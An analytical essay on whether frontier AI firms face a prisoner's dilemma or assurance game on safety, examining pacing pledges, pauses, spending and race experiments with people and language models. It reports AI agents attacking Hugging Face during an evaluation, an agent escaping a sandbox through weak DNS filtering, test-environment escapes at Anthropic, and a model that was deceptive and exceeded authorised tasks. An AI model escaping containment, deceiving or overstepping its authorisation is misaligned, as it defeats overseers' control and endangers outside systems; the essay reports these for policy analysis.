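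Not causing a catastrophe looks like a weakest link, since one reckless firm could ruin all of them. But how closely it fits depends on how reckless that firm would have to be. Suppose a catastrophe at any of three firms costs each of them 50, and a firm can spend 6 on care that removes its own chance of causing one. The table shows what a firm's care is worth to it, before subtracting the 6:

| Chance that a careless firm causes a catastrophe | Others are careful | Others are careless | Result |
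|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 7.5 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 40% | 20.0 | 7.2 | Care is always best |
| 90% | 45.0 | 0.5 | Assurance game |

When each firm's risk is small, the risks nearly add up, so one firm's care is worth almost as much when the others are careless as when they are careful. When each risk is 90 per cent, the weakest-link description is accurate, because one firm's care achieves almost nothing unless the others are careful too. The fact that one failure would ruin everyone is therefore not enough to establish an assurance game.

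The weakest-link payoffs also leave out competition for customers. A lone shirker gets 0, but a frontier firm that skips safety work may take customers from its slower rivals, even if it can't free-ride on their caution. If those customers were worth 5 to it, shirking alone would beat the 4 it gets when everyone contributes, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

The security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is another partial weakest link. If several firms have equally capable systems, a thief can go to whichever firm guards its weights worst, and the others' security does little to stop the theft. If one firm is well ahead, its security matters most. That firm also has a strong private reason to protect its weights, since a thief would take its most valuable product.

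An industry's reputation after an incident is harder to classify. A single disaster could lead to strict laws for every firm, which is the weakest-link case. Smaller incidents may gradually erode public trust, as in the sum case. But a firm may also gain customers when a rival has an embarrassing accident, in which case the rival's safety was not a public good for that firm.

These differences affect which liability rule works best. In the sum case, Varian finds that the firm that can prevent failures at the lowest cost will make the right effort if it has to pay for the others' losses. In the weakest-link case, every firm needs to be careful, and that rule can backfire because firms that expect full compensation have no reason to be. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, with liability only for firms that fall below it. With such a standard, each firm also knows what to expect of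 the others, which is useful in an assurance game.

### The part that customers pay for

Some safety work is a private good. A bank that hires an AI agent wants one that won't leak its data or delete its files, and it will pay more for a reliable one. That money goes to the developer and not to its rivals. In the sum example, a firm loses 2 by contributing. If the same work also brought it 3 in extra sales, it would contribute regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei believes that responsible practices also attract recruits, which would be another private benefit.

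Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the most developed account of these incentives in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. They accept that markets reward safety when customers can recognise it, but give several reasons why AI firms might still do too little. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and even its developers may be overconfident. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders and may exceed what a company can pay, and future generations can't sue.

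Firms therefore earn the most from safety that customers notice in daily use. They earn much less from research on controlling systems that don't exist yet, or from precautions during internal testing, because customers don't see either one. Those are also the areas where a failure might be worst.

### What firms spend and what they share

The most direct figure on spending is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That base excludes the computing power that serves customers. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 6%, safety's share would be less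 than $600 million a quarter, and probably much less, because part of the total goes to serving customers.

Computing power is a poor measure of effort, so the six per cent figure may understate Anthropic's work on safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, repeats the company's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. The figure also doesn't show by itself that Anthropic is free-riding. For that we would need to know what Anthropic would spend on safety if its rivals spent more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a hint, since the company expects its numbers to shift if firms coordinate on pacing. If that means a larger share for safety, Anthropic is now doing less than it would if firms coordinated, as we would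 expect in either game.

A firm can do more safety research without losing its technical position. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety is taken from the share that serves customers, capability research stays on schedule. When most of the extra safety research is done early, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. However, the model assumes that a regulator chooses the plan. A firm left to itself would be giving up revenue for a benefit that it shares with everyone.

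Evidence on the sharing of safety research is mixed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The proportion about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. This is weak evidence about how much effort each firm puts into safety, because a blog post and a research paper count the same, and Anthropic may just be publishing more about its products.

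The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine AI companies, shows much larger differences. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and no other company got above a D+. On preparing for existential risk, the same three got a D+ or a D and the other six failed. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

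This pattern resembles Varian's sum case, in which those with the most to gain do the work and the rest do little. It fits the weakest-link case less well, because in that case nobody has a reason to do more than the least careful member. But the leading firms also have more money and more dangerous systems, and either could explain their higher grades without any free riding.

Firms withhold some information because it would help their rivals go faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing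 it protects Anthropic's lead and may also protect the public from a faster race, but it makes METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

There has been some reciprocity too. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Two weeks later *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), published the equivalent record for Anthropic, "responding in kind", and noted that AI developers rarely share such data. A firm in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would have kept its own record private and studied its rival's. But a single exchange of charts requires little sacrifice, and firms that expect to deal with each other again might share them in either game.

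### The 2019 case for cooperation

Askell and colleagues argued that competition could push AI companies into a race to the bottom on safety, and that companies could avoid it by cooperating. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence that the other side will cooperate. The rest concern the payoffs: a high payoff when both sides cooperate, a low payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, a low payoff when both defect, and a loss that is not too painful for a side that cooperates while the other defects.

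Their argument doesn't depend on which game the firms are in. They define a collective action problem as one where everyone would gain from cooperating but each thinks it better not to, given what it expects the others to do. This definition covers both the prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game among firms that distrust each other. They note, though, that the assurance game is easier to solve, because anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse.

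"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (2019) proposes four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs, doing joint research, opening development to scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would have to depend mostly on the rewards.

Seven years later, their diagnosis has held up better than their hopes for cooperation. They wanted firms to reach a shared understanding, and the leaders of rival firms now agree in public that the danger is serious. But in 2019 they found active research collaboration between institutions "fairly limited in quantity, scale, and scope", and Kaplan's remark suggests that firms still guard their most useful data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products build on, rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. The Future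 of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, some citing what competitors might do.

Anthropic supports laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but no longer considers them enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI is advancing too fast for governments to rely on transparency alone.

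Askell and colleagues had already noticed something similar when comparing self-regulation in two other industries. They reported that the American nuclear industry's scheme, which inspects power plants and spreads good practice, is generally thought more successful than the chemical industry's. They suggested this is because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

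## What frontier firms have said and done about slowing down

Firms whose leaders call for a slowdown would behave differently in each of the three most plausible games. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would promise to slow down if everyone else did, but give up nothing in the meantime. In an assurance game, a firm would match its rivals' restraint once it believed that restraint was real, so one real slowdown should lead to others. Firms in deadlock would neither make conditional promises nor match a rival's slowdown, though they might still praise restraint in public.

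Making a statement barely lowers a firm's payoff in any game, so acts that lower it more are better evidence. But even such an act doesn't show by itself which game the firms are in. Suppose two firms are racing, and one can delay its next model, lowering its own payoff by 3, in the hope that its rival will respond by holding back. If the rival doesn't respond, the first firm goes back to racing. The table uses the payoffs from the first examples of a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, and swaps R and P in the prisoner's dilemma to make a deadlock.

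| Game | Payoff while both race | Best payoff if the rival holds back | Lowest chance of success at which the delay pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 25 | 60, by racing ahead | 9% |
| Assurance game | 25 | 50, by holding back too | 12% |
| Deadlock | 50 | 60, by racing ahead | 30% |

A firm in a prisoner's dilemma has the most to gain from its rival's restraint, because it would use that restraint to get ahead. A costly delay is therefore evidence against deadlock, but it isn't enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. To do that, we have to see what the firm does after its rival has slowed down too. A firm may also delay a model because the model isn't fit to use or sell, which would be sensible in any game.

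### Promises with conditions attached

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A firm that meant this would not mind losing to a responsible rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this attitude corresponds to zero enmity, and every team takes full precautions when enmity is zero.

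But the promise required nothing of OpenAI until a rival was near success, and OpenAI would decide whether that rival deserved help. It has never stopped competing on these grounds. In April, Altman restated the company's aims in *Our principles* (2026), and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more political than the charter and less centred on AGI.

Firms later wrote safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds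 that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

Under version 3 of its policy (2026), Anthropic is to delay development and deployment if it is ahead and the danger is serious. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead.

A clause that relaxes safeguards when a rival races shows only that P is greater than S, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and deadlock. The frameworks also imply that a firm will keep its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs, which would fit an assurance game. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would look for an excuse to abandon its safeguards, and these clauses could provide one, because each firm judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough. If two firms are level, Anthropic's rule also doesn't oblige either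 to wait, because neither has a lead to give up.

### OpenAI stops first

By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reported that signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no firm could realistically slow down alone, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic publicly supported the petition, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Such a conditional request is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in which no firm yet trusts the others.

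OpenAI was the first to take an expensive step, halting the development of its own models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The training pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). OpenAI also introduced safety monitoring that increased its use of computing power by about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause.

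OpenAI's two-week pause is only weak evidence that the race is not an assurance game. A rival that shared OpenAI's fears did not slow down too, but OpenAI was repairing a fault that had already embarrassed it, so the pause gave the rival little reason to think that the race had changed.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Both companies thus held back development for safety after discovering their own failures, and neither visibly responded to the other's restraint.

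### The September essay

By early September OpenAI wanted other firms to slow down with it. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined their article *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival firms.

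Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved no better. He asked every frontier firm to act as if the incident had happened to it. If firms had done so, one company's accident could have slowed all of them.

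Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He thinks current models can teach them a great deal about what goes wrong. In payoff terms, extra time has become more valuable, which raises R.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier firm admits embedded evaluators.
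2. Firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, inspection, whatever its rivals did. Inspection doesn't slow anyone down, and the two steps that would slow firms down depend on other people. We would expect these promises in a prisoner's dilemma, but a firm in an assurance game would also start with inspection, because it needs its rivals to trust it and needs to know that it can trust them.

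### Endorsements and dissent

Musk endorsed the call that day, writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. This is the clearest case of one firm matching another's move, and it took less than a day. Matching it required fairly little sacrifice, because a firm can admit inspectors and keep racing.

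Altman said concentrating on safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Nine days after the essay, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and listed building "an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. OpenAI said it would use the system to work on alignment and would look for ways to keep people involved. But an automated researcher would drive the self-improvement that alarmed Amodei, and OpenAI did not offer to give up that goal.

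Some prominent people rejected the call. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Sacks dared the two firms to go ahead by themselves. The most important dissenter was President Trump, who said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported this remark alongside Trump's agreement with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Trump's remark gave firms a reason not to wait for the government to impose a slowdown on everyone.

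### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI agent assigned to look up information escaped a closed test environment and reached an outside chatbot. It did so by exploiting weak filtering in the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Five days later the company announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with any internal use in which they could operate other software. According to 北京商报, OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and the company's other products stayed on sale.

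OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It probably did hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but the harm is hard to measure. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan two weeks before the announcement because it was short of computing power. Halting training may have freed some computing power for paying customers.

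On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

Cancelling a nearly finished product costs more than endorsing an essay, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI's leaders only talk about safety. But a purely self-interested firm might have made the same decision, because customers do not want an agent that deceives them. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks.

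### What the autumn's releases tell us

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models while it dealt with these problems. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks by the count of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in late October. Hassabis had endorsed pacing only weeks before this run of releases began. Anthropic also released a model in November, Claude Fable 5.2.

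This looks like the behaviour of firms in a prisoner's dilemma, which race ahead when a rival holds back. Releases are a poor measure of restraint, though, because a firm may have finished most of the work on a model long before releasing it. The firms had also endorsed a version of pacing that allows for new products. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said explicitly that pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

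Not every release aims to push capability as far as possible. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), a post on a small blog, compared models on practical tasks and found that GPT-6.2 Astra did much less reasoning per task than its predecessor. micjm suspects that OpenAI tuned the new model to save money.

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of development. Using the record that OpenAI published in November, METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and performance would suggest a slowdown. METR's figure supports Amodei's claim that progress has sped up, and it gives no sign that the firms' earlier worries about safety had slowed the underlying research. But it mostly covers the period before the September endorsements, so it doesn't show whether firms have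 slowed since.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced the first substantial slowdown that did not follow an accident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of text and gains much of its capability. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment methods and the security of the model's weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment.

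Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase almost half its lead. METR's calculation makes the sacrifice look larger still, because six weeks of progress at the present rate would equal about 42 weeks at the old rate if Anthropic's progress has accelerated as much as OpenAI's.

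These figures are an upper limit on the cost of the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and the company can use its computers for something else. Better security for the weights is also in its commercial interest. Still, the delay is hard to reconcile with deadlock, and a firm in a prisoner's dilemma that expected no response would have had little reason to choose it.

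Anthropic's pretraining delay fits well with the version of the assurance game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where a leader can try slowing down and start racing again if its rival doesn't respond. Anthropic has kept that option by naming a month in which pretraining will begin. However, Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard Anthropic had set for itself, and did not say that OpenAI's pauses had prompted it. We therefore can't count the delay as a response to OpenAI, even though it came about two months after OpenAI's second pause.

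### Fourteen days alone, or ninety together

Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei considers this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

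The two numbers allow an unusually direct comparison between what a firm will do alone and what it says it would accept if every firm had to do it. Suppose a firm trains four such models a year. A 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for 56 days a year. A 60-day wait would raise that to 240 days and a 90-day wait to 360, so the firm would almost always be using an older model for that research.

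Anthropic's own wait is thus between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants for the whole industry. We would expect this gap if a firm loses by restraining itself alone, as it does in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A firm in deadlock would not want the longer wait unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more. Because the proposal is for a law, we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would wait 90 days if its rivals did so voluntarily, as a firm would in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

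Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy is ambiguous too. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one firm shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers makes others copy them. He says that when recruits told rival firms they had chosen Anthropic for a particular practice, those firms soon took an interest in it. But he concedes that this works best for the leading firm, and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which induces its rivals to do both. He thinks this is not worth doing if even the best firm's precautions are inadequate. A rival could reasonably conclude from Anthropic's conduct either that it is ready to slow down or that it means to stay ahead.

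### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded with a statement the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier firm should be willing to make the same commitment. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A firm would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

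If Altman and Brockman mean what they wrote, OpenAI prefers joint restraint to a race that ends in a loss of control. That would rule out deadlock if they think the race is likely to end that way. Their statement doesn't show whether T is greater than R, because they may believe that OpenAI could build superintelligence first and keep control of it. It also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

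The statement also leaves out everything that would require firms to give something up. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that firms respected it, or what would happen to a firm that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education technologist Stephen Downes was harsher, calling it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That goes too far, since a shared measure of capability would be useful to firms that wanted to agree on a limit, though a firm can endorse such a measure without slowing down.

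In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would slow down. By 5 December no other frontier firm had announced a comparable delay, but five days is too short to count that as a refusal. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had already paused twice while Anthropic was still training. Each firm has now made a costly move that the other has praised, but we can't trace a delay by either firm to the other's move.

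The next evidence should come in January. If no rival has slowed down by then and Anthropic begins pretraining, its decision will be consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. If OpenAI or Google postpones its next training run, Anthropic will have to choose between extending its own delay and taking the lead.

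## What people and AI models do when they play these games

Outsiders can't see a firm's payoffs, so its conduct often fits more than one game. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and therefore knows which game the players are in. Experiments can show how people respond to a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but not which one AI firms face.

### Why large groups do worse than pairs

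In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had people play a weakest-link game. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player's earnings rose by 20 cents for every step in the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for every step in the player's own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

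This is an assurance game, because everyone was best off when the whole group chose an effort of 7, and nobody could gain by choosing less while the rest stayed at 7. Yet in groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds, and most players lowered theirs too. Pairs that stayed together usually reached 7.

Players' doubt about what others would do appears to have driven these results, according to *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991). *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997) points out that the players were uncertain only about each other's choices. AI firms are also unsure what their rivals want and how fast they are actually going, which should make coordination even harder. But there are fewer frontier firms than players in those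 large groups, which should help. Economists disagree about whether such coordination failures are common or exceptional.

### What talking first can do

Letting people talk before they choose can prevent some of these failures. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested this by letting pairs of players send non-binding messages. In the game most like a stag hunt, where one move was less risky than the other, players always reached the better equilibrium if both could send a message, but not if only one could. This is probably because a player who sends a promise and hears nothing back doesn't know whether the other believed it. In a second type of game, which had a cooperative move, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce failures.

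One-way messages were more effective in Charness's later experiment, where they raised coordination on the better outcome from 16 per cent to between 38 and 86 per cent, depending on the conditions.

If firms are in an assurance game, this suggests that Altman and other leaders helped by answering Amodei's call for pacing in September, since an unanswered call would have reassured nobody. But Cooper's players knew the payoffs, while firms have to guess their rivals' payoffs. Firms also have a motive to mislead, because each would probably like its rivals to slow down regardless of its own plans.

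### A race with a prize and a risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a game that looks more like an AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the players at random and asked each to act for a company racing towards "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move (restraining), which took their company forward 1 step, and an unsafe move (racing), which took it forward 1.5. Each player then saw what the other had done. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

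The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups of players. If the maximum was 60 per cent and half the winner's moves were unsafe, the chance was 30 per cent. The loser faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

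Those points were as follows, with the player's own payoff in each cell:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays safe | R = 1 | S = 0.6 |
| Player plays unsafe | T = 2.4 | P = 2 |

Each round on its own is a deadlock game, because an unsafe move earns 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones.

The accumulated risk makes the race as a whole a different game. Two players who are always safe each earn 9 points over nine rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. Two players who are always unsafe each earn 18 points over the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 68, but they keep these points only if they avoid a setback. If p is the maximum risk, their expected payoff is 68(1 − p), which is less than 59 once p exceeds about 13 per cent.

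Suppose each player had to be either always safe or always unsafe. The expected payoffs for the whole race would then be:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.68 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 0.03 |

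On this simplified view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the groups played in that range.

However, the players could change their minds every round, which brings back the temptation to be unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the race is worth about 99 points to that player, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. A few unsafe moves can therefore help a player even where constant unsafe play would be ruinous, much as a firm that can choose any speed may gain by going slightly faster than a safe pace. But the rival sees the unsafe move at once and can respond.

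### Players copied each other

The players made unsafe moves 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. The researchers also measured people's taste for risk with a choice of gambles before the race, and it did not predict how they played.

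The results did not differ between 60 and 90 per cent, even though the critical belief in the simplified game drops from 0.68 to 0.03. The researchers' model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, predicted that unsafe moves would fall from 98 to 2 per cent. So we can't assume that people will slow down as soon as the danger makes it worthwhile. But these players had little money at stake and may not have worked out the odds, whereas executives have much more reason to do so.

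The higher figure at 10 per cent risk is harder to interpret. The researchers added that group after the first results did not match their model's predictions. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. When the researchers allowed for nationality and several other factors, they found no statistically significant difference between the three risk levels after the first round.

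The rival's last move was the strongest influence the study found on a player's choice. In one of the simpler statistical models, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied a player's odds of being unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Players who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

We would expect players to copy each other in an assurance game, where a player's best move depends on the rival's. But people also do this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, often by playing "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then repeating the other player's last move. So if Google delayed a model because OpenAI had delayed one, that alone would not show that the two were in an assurance game.

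Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weak. After a round in which both players played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next. This pattern was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it was absent after a player's own unsafe move. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that the results don't establish cause and effect.

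The design's biggest limitation as a model of AI firms is that a setback hurts only the winner, so a player can escape the danger by losing, whereas an AI disaster could ruin every firm. The players also saw every move immediately, which AI firms cannot do.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same race to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two were from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic, and each played against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For people it was 56 per cent.

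The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues give a full breakdown for five of them, which the next table sets beside the human results:

| Player | Unsafe moves at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
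| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest. Its overall rate of unsafe decisions was 33 per cent, so it was probably nearly always safe at 60 per cent risk too. In the simplified version of the race, this pattern is the best policy for a player who expects its rival to do the same. But Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a rival that behaved differently.

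GPT-5.4-nano's rates are close to people's, but it seems to reach them differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight in the predictions for people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 per cent, though it was unsafe much less often.

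Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four styles of play, and the two most common styles accounted for 50 and 39 per cent of them. GPT-5-nano played in a single style 99 per cent of the time. A simulation that filled an industry with copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety among human players, including the unusually cautious or reckless ones.

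Instructions made an even larger difference. The researchers told some models how much appetite for risk the executive whose role they were playing had. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When people's own appetite for risk was measured, it had almost no connection with how they played. Much of what a model does in this race may therefore reflect its instructions rather than the payoffs.

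It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The larger models may do better, but their choices don't prove that they had worked out the odds.

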